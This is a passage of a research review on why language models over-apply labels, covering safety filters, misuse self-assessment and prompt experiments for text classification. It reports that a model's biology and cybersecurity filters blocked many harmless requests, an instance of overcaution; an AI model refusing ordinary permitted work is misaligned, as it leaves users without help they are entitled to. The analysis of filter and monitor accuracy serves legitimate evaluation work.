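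Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, reports that the filter fires 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In August, Anthropic had applied the same figure to all biology-related fallbacks, including those on professional research. The two statements would be equivalent only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks had been on elementary questions.

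In the same announcement, Anthropic promised users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so fewer interventions do not necessarily mean that the filter applies its definition better. In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but said that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

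The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it retains strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic does not appear to have published a false positive rate for Fable 5.2, so the September comparisons are the latest evidence. They suggest far fewer false flags than in June but do not give an absolute rate.

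### Why a false flag may not be a misread rule

Anthropic says it deliberately set the filters to trigger on requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, which *Redeploying Fable 5* describes as much larger than in any previous launch. A blocked question about giraffes is therefore not proof that the classifier ignored its instructions.

A simple cost calculation shows why an operator might do this. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is dangerous, $C_m$ the cost of answering a dangerous request and $C_f$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

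$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If the operator considers missing a dangerous request 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the cut-off for blocking is a 0.1% chance that the request is dangerous. The filter would then block a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless. That block would very probably be a false positive, even if the classifier interpreted the definition and estimated the risk correctly.

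Whether a block counts as an error also depends on how broad the policy is. The rules Anthropic described at launch sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so blocking all 15 school biology questions was roughly what the company intended. The surprising results would be the 6 college chemistry questions that got through. Under the August rules, nearly all of the same 15 blocks would be errors. Patro's request is harder to classify because Anthropic's announcements only outline the rules and leave unclear whether gene-sequencing software counts as biology.

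The case is therefore weaker evidence of over-inference than the audits of nudge articles or Apache emails, where the researchers could compare each label with the written exclusion. Without the full policy, outsiders cannot apply Halterman and Keith's test of what a perfect expert would have done. The August improvement does not identify the cause either, because Anthropic changed the rules and the training data together, and its diagram shows the boundary moving as well. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at detecting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests. That may be true, but a better classifier, narrower rules and a smaller safety margin would each reduce fallbacks.

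### Models that label user conversations

Some systems label conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, then adds a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Because the instruction is short, the labels probably depend heavily on the concept of harm Claude learned in training.

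Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger, prompted classifier. With Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

Because harmful conversations are rare, that 1% can still mean that most flags are wrong. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 out of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the same conversations and another 9,990 that the stronger classifier did not. About 93% of its flags would then be wrong, judged against the stronger classifier. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in a hundred, 56% would be wrong. This may be acceptable for a preliminary screen whose priority scores determine what people look at first.

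However, the standard is also a model's judgment. If both classifiers wrongly treat a novelist's question about poison as harmful, their agreement counts as a success. A correct flag can also count as an error. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so it was evidently right in some cases where it disagreed with them.

Researchers who study how people use chatbots face a similar validation problem when they have a model sort conversations by purpose. For instance, they may want to count conversations in which people seek emotional support, but not those in which someone is writing fiction about a lonely character. Suppose they require the model to agree with human labels on more than 80% of conversations, and 30 of 1,000 conversations belong in the category. A model that finds all 30 but also labels 190 others agrees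 with the humans on 81% and passes. Yet 86% of its positive labels are wrong, and it puts the category's share at 22% instead of 3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would reveal the problem, since it is only 0.20 for this model.

Small validation samples add to the problem. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain only about 6 true cases of a category this rare. Even if the model found all 6, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 54% to 100%, so it could still miss nearly half the cases in the full collection.

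## Why wording that resembles a category triggers the label

The operator of a safety filter may deliberately choose a low cut-off that blocks harmless questions. That doesn't explain the wrong labels on the Apache emails or the nudge articles, because there the researchers asked for a plain decision and supplied the exclusion criteria. Research on language models offers at least seven explanations, and one short email can illustrate them all: "As a mentor on this project, I vote yes."

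The email is invented, but Dunivin and colleagues had to deal with messages like it. When they had a second model recheck GPT-4o's Mentor Engagement labels, they told it to be suspicious of email writers who say they are mentors without connecting this to the state of the project. The codebook entry runs to about 105 words and lists the mentors' level of activity as one factor. The invented email is a near miss because it gives only a mentor's opinion of the project, which the entry excludes unless the email also describes the quality of the mentoring.

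### The label name carries its own meaning

A model has seen the words "mentor" and "engagement" many times in training, and it applies their everyday meaning to the task. In the everyday sense, a mentor who votes is engaged. If the category's name influences the model more than the definition does, the model will assign the label even though the prompt excludes this case. Changing only the name should then change the answer.

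Azizi and colleagues provide the best causal evidence for this. They compared four open typed decision models. One followed the definitions, but the other three followed the option names instead. The software for those three wrote each option's name into the model's input next to its definition. This explained the split, whereas the models' size, architecture and training objective did not. The effect disappeared when Azizi and colleagues removed the names, and it appeared in the fourth model when they added names to its input without changing the model itself.

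*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports a related test that swapped the names of two opposite options but kept their definitions. A model that followed the definitions would choose the same definition as before and return the other name. Instead, the swap affected decisions on every property tested and sometimes reversed the ranking of the scores.

In both tests, the name can openly contradict the definition. The conflict in the mentor email is milder because the definition is about mentors and only its boundary is in dispute. The tests therefore show that a name can override a definition, but not how often this happens with texts that fall just outside the definition.

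Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested whether labelled examples can override the meaning a model has already learned for a label. The study gave eight open models (1 to 12 billion parameters) up to eight examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews marked negative. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.4% without examples. With eight reversed examples, 47.4% of its answers matched the true label and 52.6% matched the reversed one.

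In Krishna Kumar's experiment, accuracy fell as the number of reversed examples grew, which suggests that small models partly adopted the reversed labels. On sentiment tasks, one reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, because a measure called the semantic override rate was exactly zero. That measure counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible when there are only two labels. The prompts contained no definitions, so the experiment compares the influence of label names with that of examples.

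Šuppa and Kopčan offer weaker evidence on whether written conventions limit the influence of the category name's meaning. When they deleted the sentences stating annotation conventions from their optimized questions, scores fell by 1.3 points. The drop was not statistically significant, and it did not differ significantly from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text.

### Shared words

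The model may simply match a word in the text with a word in the label. Halterman and Keith describe a news report with the word "rally" in its first sentence. Mistral-7B labelled it a rally, although the event clearly fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

If models rely on this shortcut, they should also miss true cases that lack the word. Mäntylä and colleagues attributed no wrong exclusions in their software-engineering reviews to keywords, but they attributed some likely candidates to missing information in the abstract. In the review of women in open-source software, models rejected several relevant papers whose abstracts lacked terms such as "contribution" or "participation". The shortcut would explain those rejections equally well.

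*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested small classifiers trained to use a language model's internal states to detect malicious requests. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". This shows how easily a detector can learn to depend on such words. But these classifiers learned from examples, not a written definition, so the result doesn't show that a model with a codebook makes the same mistake.

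In event detection, a model has to find the word in a sentence that signals a certain kind of event. *Keyword-Centric Prompting for One-Shot Event Detection with Self-Generated Rationale Enhancements* (2025) reports that adding typical keywords to the prompt cut false positives by more than half. With Llama 2 13B, an old model, and two examples, precision rose from 5.4% to 32.7% while recall fell from 60.8% to 48.4%. If matching words were the main cause of over-labelling, adding keywords should have made it worse. Most of the model's answers, especially the correct ones, were not on the keyword list. The keywords seem to have clarified what counts as an event.

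### Filled gaps

A model may also add inferences that the text doesn't make. A mentor who votes has presumably followed the project, and a mentor who follows a project is presumably active. The label then seems to fit, because "Activity level of mentors" is on the list of factors. But the email supports only the fact that a mentor voted.

This explanation applies even when the text and the label share no words. It also implies that the error should disappear if the text rules out the missing step. Almost all the evidence comes from people reading the errors. Liu and colleagues and Mäntylä and colleagues both found more unsupported inferences than keyword errors in their audits. Mäntylä and colleagues also attributed 14 wrong exclusions to the same broad cause, which includes mishandled negation, so mistaken inference does not always add labels.

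The closest thing to an experiment is a design choice by Liu and colleagues, who had a model sort candidate concepts into four groups: stated in the passage, logically required by it, plausibly inferred from it, or irrelevant. In preliminary tests, the model identified relevant concepts better this way than when it chose only between relevant and irrelevant. This is consistent with models otherwise blurring "required" and "plausible", but they give no figures, and the improvement might have come from having more options.

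### Negated rules

Exclusion criteria usually contain a word such as "not". A model might recognize the rule's subject, here a mentor's perspective, but fail to apply the negation. If so, the same rule should work better when worded positively.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews tests from 2023 which found that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation. Larger models did no better, or even did worse, unless they had been further trained to follow instructions.

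Newer models still make such errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
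| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Size helped within the Gemma family. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four of the open models. In Gemma 3 12B, the negation shifted the internal state at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the shift helps cause the change of answer. The shift weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour a stock alternative such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the suppression can be too weak to overcome it.

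By analogy, a strong association between "mentor" and Mentor Engagement would be the hardest kind for a "do not apply" rule to suppress. The analogy is imperfect because Yoon and colleagues asked the model to come up with any wrong answer of the right type, which is an odd request. A codebook states a condition and offers a valid answer for the excluded text.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes understanding a prohibition from complying with it. Models that use a forbidden word may still have partly suppressed it, which suggests that they understood the instruction.

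Other results show that models can follow prohibitions well. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Without a list of the forbidden words, the models avoided them in only 24.7% to 34.0% of their descriptions. With the list, Gemma 3 4B complied 98.5% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 92.3%. With reasoning turned off, accuracy dropped to 72.2%.

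Evidence from clinical trials also suggests that models have no general difficulty with exclusion. *TrialMatchAI* (2025) used a fine-tuned model to check patients against trial entry criteria. Experts reviewed 950 decisions and found that the model was 88.8% accurate on inclusion criteria that a patient met and 89.7% accurate on exclusion criteria that a patient violated. But exclusion may be easy here because the rules don't contain a "not". A trial's exclusion criterion typically describes a condition in positive terms, such as having a certain disease, and the model only has to decide whether the patient has it.

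*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models writing software seemed to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". The models also followed more than 99% of rules that matched their coding defaults, but compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that conflicted with those defaults. People mostly write "do not use Y" when they expect the model to use Y, so negative rules tend to conflict with the model's defaults, and this conflict may cause the failures attributed to negation. Exclusion criteria have the same confound, because researchers write them for the texts most likely to get the wrong label.

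### Rules lost in the prompt

A long prompt or a poorly placed rule might also lead a model to label text as if the rule weren't there. In that case, moving the rule closer to the text should help. This explanation is plausible for a rule as short as the manifesto codebook's exclusion of education. Reversing the order of a codebook changed many labels, but it wasn't shown to increase over-labelling.

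A model can also lose a rule when a criterion combines it with another. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a criterion that checked both whether a paper was in English and whether it described a prototype without a methodological perspective. The model completely lost the result of the language check. Rewording the criteria made several of them easier for models to interpret, but the mean F1 rose only from 0.16 to 0.19.

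The Apache emails are evidence that codebook length is not the main cause of overly broad labeling. GPT-4o received a separate prompt for each code, so the Mentor Engagement prompt did not include the rules for the other five. A long email could still have made the model follow the rules less reliably, but the rules were short and prominent.

### Mentioning a category without being an instance of it

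Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes "Jews are greedy" uses a slander, while someone who quotes that sentence to rebut it only mentions it. A model that does not separate the two will label the rebuttal as hate speech.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on harmful statements and replies that challenged them. Their prompts defined the classes. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation for uses of the harmful language. When asked directly whether a text was hate speech or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation.

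The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies on which it had failed the use-mention test, but only 4.5% of those on which it had passed. This could be because some replies are harder than others. Better evidence of a link is that Gligorić and colleagues reduced both kinds of error with prompts that taught the model the distinction between use and mention. GPT-4 is old, but at least one of the newer models that Wang and Song tested still made such errors.

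Confusing use with mention can't explain the label on the mentor email, because its author is a mentor and isn't debating the importance of mentoring. That confusion could explain the label on an email that asks whether mentor engagement should count when members judge a project. For this code, Dunivin and colleagues found that such meta-discussion caused errors much less often than misreadings of the definition did.

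### Safety training and yes-or-no questions

The last explanation is that models tend to answer yes regardless of the text. One suggested cause is safety training, which might make a model too quick to label text harmful. This could affect categories such as hate speech or weapons, but is unlikely to affect one such as mentoring.

There is little evidence that safety training causes models to apply labels too broadly, even for categories that involve harm. Gligorić and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a variant that had not received reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training based on people's ratings of a model's answers. The variant without this training mistook 18.0% of the replies to hate speech for real hate, compared with 6.8% for the chat version. For misinformation, the figures were 34.4% and 8.1%. The two models may differ in other ways, but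 if safety training caused these errors, the chat version should have made more of them. Similarly trained models also erred in opposite directions on the hate-speech benchmarks, which is further evidence against this explanation.

The other suggested source is the yes-or-no question. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which is called acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts. For example, the models had to classify a clause as "Valid" or "Void" under a neutral prompt, and answer yes or no to whether it was valid under another. The table shows how often the models chose the first option, or its equivalent, on the 3,394 English items.

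| Model | Neutral choice | Yes-or-no question | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 |

The yes-or-no question reduced positive answers for every model, which is the opposite of acquiescence. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

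The last column does not support Braun's conclusion that models are biased toward the word "no" in English. In that column, "no" means choosing the first option. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, but matching its neutral answers would have required 2,129. All the new wordings moved answers away from the option that came first in the neutral prompt, so that prompt may have favoured whatever it listed first.

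Some models are also strongly biased toward the negative label. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models could recognize Turkish light-verb constructions, in which the verb adds little meaning of its own. When given no examples, Llama-3.1-8B found none of the 49 true cases.

A bias toward applying the label may still matter for individual models. Texts that narrowly fall outside the definition are close to the boundary, so even a slight bias would affect them before it affected unrelated texts. These errors would look as if the texts' resemblance to the category had caused them.

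### Why a model's stated reason is weak evidence

Asking the model why it chose a label may not show which of these explanations is correct. If it writes that the email's author is an active mentor, it might have filled a gap in the email, or it might be justifying a label that the word "mentor" had triggered.

A model's explanations can improve without its labels improving. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 definitions and examples for classifying hate speech, the overlap between its explanations and human ones rose from 0.05 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The Matthews correlation coefficient for its labels fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30.

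The mismatch is more direct in the software-engineering reviews, where models sometimes gave a correct rationale but a wrong decision. Mäntylä and colleagues also found that some overall decisions contradicted the models' own answers on the individual criteria.

Dunivin and colleagues used GPT-4o's rationales to classify its errors, and Mäntylä and colleagues consulted rationales where they had them. Their counts of each type of error are less reliable because they partly reflect what the models wrote about their decisions, which may differ from what caused those decisions.

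### Edits that would separate the explanations

Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence of why a model applied a label than reading its rationales does. Suppose a model labels the mentor email "Mentor Engagement". For each possible explanation, the table lists an edit that should remove the label if that explanation is right.

| Explanation | Edit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The name outweighs the definition | Rename the category "Code M" throughout the prompt | Causal, for typed decision models with conflicting names |
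| Shared words | Change "a mentor on" to "the person assigned to guide" | Mostly from reading errors |
| Filled gaps | Add "I am not commenting on the mentoring" | Mostly from reading errors |
| Negated rule | Write "Apply only if the email describes the quality of the mentoring" | Causal for answering questions, untested for exclusion criteria |
| Lost rule | Move the unchanged rule next to the email | Causal for changes in labels, but not for over-labelling |
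| Use and mention | None, since the email does not debate the category | Causal for counter-speech |
| Lean toward "yes" | Offer "Mentor Engagement" and "other", in both orders | Mostly contrary |

Some of these edits distinguish similar explanations well. Replacing "mentor" with "the person assigned to guide this project" keeps the meaning but removes the word, so if the label stays, word matching was not necessary. The added sentence about not commenting contains the word "mentoring", so the label should stay if word matching is the cause, but not if gap-filling is. Renaming the category is less decisive, because "mentor" still appears in the definition. The email also contains the word "yes", which might prompt a "yes" answer, so the experimenter should also try "I vote in favour".

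Any of several edits may remove the label from the same email. Suppose the model applies the label whenever a score is above zero, and that the name adds 1.5, the shared word adds 1 and the exclusion rule subtracts 2. The total is 0.5, so the email gets the label. Removing the name lowers the score to −1, removing the word lowers it to −0.5, and strengthening the rule's effect from −2 to −3 also lowers it to −0.5. Each edit removes the label, although no single influence explains the error. The experimenter therefore needs many near misses, as well as combinations of edits, to measure how much each influence contributes.

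The test also needs emails that belong in the category, such as "Our mentors answered every question within a day." If an edit removes the label from these too, it has only made the model less likely to apply the label overall. None of the studies above ran this full set of edits on the same near misses.

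## Experiments on prompt wording and task design

Researchers usually can't retrain a model that labels too broadly, but they can rewrite its prompt. Common advice is to give the model an expert role, format the instructions with headings and lists, and ask for step-by-step reasoning. In the experiments described so far, more detailed codebooks and labelled examples raised accuracy, but none of Kotte's four general instructions corrected all three models. Newer studies compare prompt designs more systematically, though they rarely count near misses separately.

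### Human codebooks used as prompts

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) took three codebooks from experimental economics and varied how much of each they gave the model. One codebook defines when a player in an investment game has promised to invest. The other two sort messages by how many steps of strategic reasoning they show. In a jury game, for example, a level-1 player votes according to a private clue, while a level-2 player also considers how the others will vote.

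Çelebi and Penczynski tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters, making about 703,000 calls in March and April 2026. Their prompts ranged from a one-line description of the categories to complete definitions with the rules of the game, any relevant theory and the codebook's worked examples. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the human ones with the one-line description, with the full text but no examples, and with the full text and examples.

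| Model | Promises | Jury game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 → 88.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 → 84.0 | 49.6 → 81.0 → 81.7 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 → 72.0 | 52.5 → 70.2 → 78.3 | 53.1 → 68.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 → 86.7 | 50.1 → 83.0 → 83.6 | 43.6 → 74.6 → 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 → 78.5 | 53.1 → 70.8 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 → 68.2 |

The paper reports as its main result that all four models reach 82% to 88% agreement when prompted with human codebooks. However, that is GPT 5.4's range across the three tasks, and the other three models ranged from 68% to 87%.

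Adding full definitions, rules and theory to the prompt helped most on the strategic tasks, where GPT 5.4 gained more than 30 points. Models have probably seen little text about the categories in those tasks during training. On promises, a familiar concept, the same additions had almost no effect on GPT 5.4, and Qwen 397B lost 4 points.

Presentation mattered much less. With the full text in the prompt, changing the format had a significant effect in only 2 of 48 comparisons, and giving the model an expert role alone never did. GPT 5.4 gained about 3 points on two tasks when the prompt named the type of game. Padding the codebook with further explanation or irrelevant text made no significant difference to GPT 5.4. Extra material could make the smaller models perform worse. On the jury task, they did best with full category definitions but little or no background.

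Reasoning did not substitute for a full definition. With only the one-line description, turning on reasoning lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy on the jury task by 11.5 points. With the full definition, reasoning made no significant difference to GPT 5.4's accuracy on any task. The other three models gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on the promises task from reasoning when they had the full definition but no examples.

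Other studies also found general techniques such as expert roles and step-by-step reasoning unreliable. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open models on four political science tasks and found that these techniques sometimes improved the labels and sometimes made them worse. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes*, tried more than a thousand prompts for finding psychological concepts such as gratitude in people's writing. The definition and the framing of the task mattered most. Roles, reasoning and explanations helped only slightly, and only when added to poor prompts.

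Çelebi and Penczynski describe experimental economics as a best case, because the players' messages cover a narrow subject and the codebooks are unusually detailed. The scoring also favours the models, since it includes only items on which both annotators agreed. In an earlier version of the study, Çelebi and Penczynski report that the annotators agreed on 89.9% of the promise items. If GPT 5.4 had matched a third judge on half of the discarded items, its accuracy on promises would fall from 88% to about 84%. Some hard cases remain in the test, because the annotators had disagreed much more often before they resolved their differences.

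### Exclusions that appear only in the examples

*Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2025), the earlier version, includes the promise codebook, which helps explain why examples mattered so much. The codebook defines a promise as a message that gives others reason to expect a certain course of action from the player. "Let's do 200" arguably fits, since someone who proposes investing 200 pence will probably invest it. But in the worked examples, this message is not a promise, and neither is "100 sounds good" or "200 each?", although answering "agree" to "200 each?" counts as one.

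The definition omits these exclusions. An expert who had only the definition could reasonably count a proposal as a promise, so by Halterman and Keith's test the incomplete codebook would be at fault. Ten of the 21 labelled example messages are not promises, and all ten are close to the boundary.

With reasoning turned on and no examples, GPT 5.4 scored about 83% with the one-line description but only 73% with the full text. This may be because the full definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "promise". A model that followed it carefully would then apply the label more often than people did and agree less with the human labels.

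The 2026 paper reports accuracy on the promise task but doesn't separate the errors into false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't show whether most were false positives. The only direct evidence on the direction of errors comes from older models and a separate set of 38 messages, for which Çelebi and Penczynski varied whether a message had to meet the definition "probably" or "certainly".

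| Who labelled the messages | Promises with "probably" | Promises with "certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 27 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 23 |

GPT-3.5 labelled nearly every message a promise. GPT-4 matched the human count with the looser wording and fell slightly below it with the stricter one. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning raised its count by one or two. Changing a single word can therefore make a category narrower, but 38 messages are too few to measure the effect well.

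### One question or two about hostile comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of political parties and used a language model to select 25,974 that seemed to concern immigration. They then had GPT-5.2 label these comments using two prompts.

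GPT-5.2 classified comments using two prompts. One had a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. The other had two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A program assigned the label only if both answers were yes. The share of comments labelled anti-immigrant was 30.2% with the single question and 21.8% with the two questions.

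Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, labelled 30.6% when asked the two questions, or 32.0% with its reasoning turned off. Hakimi and colleagues did not run the single-question prompt on Qwen3.5, so these figures can't show whether splitting the question helped it.

To check the labels, six crowdworkers answered the same two questions about 5,000 of the comments. For each prompt, the published rates and agreement also allow an estimate of the errors in each direction. With the single question, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the crowdworkers on 24.0% of the comments, or 1,200, and assigned 860 more positive labels than they did. If $W$ is the number of wrong positive labels and $M$ the number of missed cases, then

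$$W + M = 1{,}200, \qquad W - M = 860$$

which gives $W = 1{,}030$ and $M = 170$. The table applies the same calculation to the other prompts and rounds the results.

| Labeller | Labelled anti-immigrant | Agreement with crowdworkers | Wrong labels | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 22.8% | | | |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 76.0% | 1,030 | 170 |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% | 570 | 300 |
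| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 77.6% | 920 | 200 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 38.9% | 76.0% | 1,000 | 200 |

The two-question prompt removed nearly half of GPT-5.2's wrong labels, but recall fell from about 85% to 73%. Agreement improved, although a researcher who needs to find every hostile comment might prefer the single question. The human labels are also uncertain, because 3,800 of these comments were each read by only one crowdworker, and the share that individual crowdworkers labelled anti-immigrant ranged from 17.5% to 36.9%.

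The rates in this table are higher than those for the full collection because Hakimi and colleagues enriched the sample, aiming for 40% of it to be comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled anti-immigrant with the single question. Because they drew their test set from this sample, its human rate of 21.7% is not comparable with GPT-5.2's rate of 21.8% on the full collection with the two-question prompt, although they point out that the two are close. Reweighting the crowdworkers' labels to undo the enrichment gives a human rate of about 19% for the full collection. By that estimate, the two-question prompt still labelled about 3 percentage points too many comments as anti-immigrant, and the single question about 12 points too many.

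### What else changed between the two prompts

Hakimi and colleagues attribute the improvement to splitting the task into two questions, but the prompts also defined the category differently. The single-question prompt counted subtle implications and "opposition towards" immigration policies as anti-immigrant, although the researchers wanted to exclude opposition to policies. The two-question prompt asked about negative portrayals of people, used the crowdworkers' German guidelines and required a one-sentence reason for each answer. A single question with the narrower definition might have removed many of the same errors. The single-question prompt produced the most wrong labels even though it told the model to default to "not anti-immigrant" for ambiguous comments.

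The first question explicitly includes immigration policy, so comments criticizing policy should get a "yes" there and a "no" on the second question. In explaining the split's effect, however, Hakimi and colleagues write that these comments get a "no" on the first question. If the split helped, it was probably by making the model judge the portrayal of immigrants separately from the topic.

Human annotators also seemed to benefit from the two questions. In a pilot with one overall question, agreement among ten annotators was 0.175, where 0 is chance. In the main study, it was between 0.43 and 0.49. However, the main study also used new annotators and excluded two of them after a qualification test, which could also explain the higher agreement.

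The new prompt's effect on agreement varied by topic. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 62% to 34%, close to the human rate of 33%, and agreement rose from 60% to 75%. On comments about Islam, its rate fell from 87% to 63%, close to the human rate of 66%, but agreement fell from 68% to 50%. The drop in agreement is uncertain because there were only 38 of these comments.

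The models still over-labelled comments about border control with every prompt. They labelled between 78% and 96% of the 51 such comments anti-immigrant, while the crowdworkers labelled 33%. With the single question, GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled a typical comment that translates as "This border was protected before too". The second question in the split prompt lists demands for stricter borders as a form of negative portrayal, which may have encouraged over-labelling. But the crowdworkers had the same guideline and labelled far fewer comments, so the wording can't fully explain the over-labelling.

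An independent expert also labelled 120 comments and disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29. In 26 of those cases, Qwen3.5 had applied the label and the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, Qwen3.5 repeatedly inferred a reference to immigrants that the text did not contain, or treated a restrictive position on immigration as contempt for immigrants. The first error is the gap-filling that Liu and colleagues found in biomedical passages. Asking separately whether the comment mentioned immigrants did not eliminate this error.

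### Evidence for individual techniques

Several more specific techniques seem well suited to near misses, but researchers have mostly tested them indirectly.

A prompt can state an exclusion criterion as a positive test. For example, "Do not apply this category to policy criticism" becomes "Apply this category only if the comment attacks immigrants as people". Yoon and colleagues' work on negation gives a reason to expect the positive wording to work better. Anglin and colleagues cite general advice to prefer positive statements, but note that such advice does not always have empirical support. No published experiment appears to compare the two wordings of the same exclusion criterion on the same near misses.

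Another option is to give near misses their own category, such as "criticism of immigration policy", so that the model can assign them a correct label instead of having to reject one that seems to fit. Liu and colleagues' separate group for plausible inferences offers weak support for this. But a model can also put true cases in the added category, as happened with the neutral label in Kotte's abortion task.

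Neutral label names, such as "Code M", could reduce the influence of a name's everyday meaning. Removing the names helped in Azizi and colleagues' typed decision models, but placeholder names lowered scores in Halterman and Keith's tests of ordinary language models. Anglin and colleagues cite the opposite advice, to choose a name that matches common usage so that the model can draw on its training. A neutral name probably makes most sense when the codebook's meaning differs sharply from the everyday one. No one has yet tested whether neutral names reduce wrong labels on near misses.

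Negative examples have the best support. Adding the promise codebook's examples, nearly half of which were negative, raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 14 points. But Çelebi and Penczynski did not test the positive and negative examples separately, so the gain could have come from either. Mishra and colleagues found that examples can outweigh definitions, which is another reason to include near misses. It is also a reason to choose them carefully, because an example that contradicts the definition may broaden the category. Contradictory instructions often reduce performance in reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer*.

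Requiring the model to quote the passage that supports its label should help most when the model has filled a gap, because there may be nothing suitable to quote. It would help less with word matching, since the model could quote the misleading word. It could also fail on counter-speech, where the hateful words are in the text. None of the studies described here compares the same prompt with and without a required quotation. The reasons in the TikTok prompt were short explanations, which a model can write without pointing to specific words.

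The prompt could also put the exclusion criteria before the definition, or have the model check them first. There is no direct evidence on whether this reduces over-labelling. He and colleagues' reversed codebooks show that order affects the labels, but not that putting exclusions first would make the labels more accurate. Checking exclusions first could also cause under-labelling if the model rejects a text as soon as one seems relevant. For example, it might reject a comment that criticizes the government and insults immigrants because policy criticism is excluded, even though the comment belongs in the category.

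### A vague prompt and a rewritten version

The following example illustrates how some of these techniques fit together. It is not an experimental result, and both the prompts and the near miss are invented. The aim is to find hostility to immigrants and leave out criticism of immigration policy. A vague prompt might read:

> Is this comment anti-immigrant? Do not count reasonable criticism of immigration policy. Answer yes or no.

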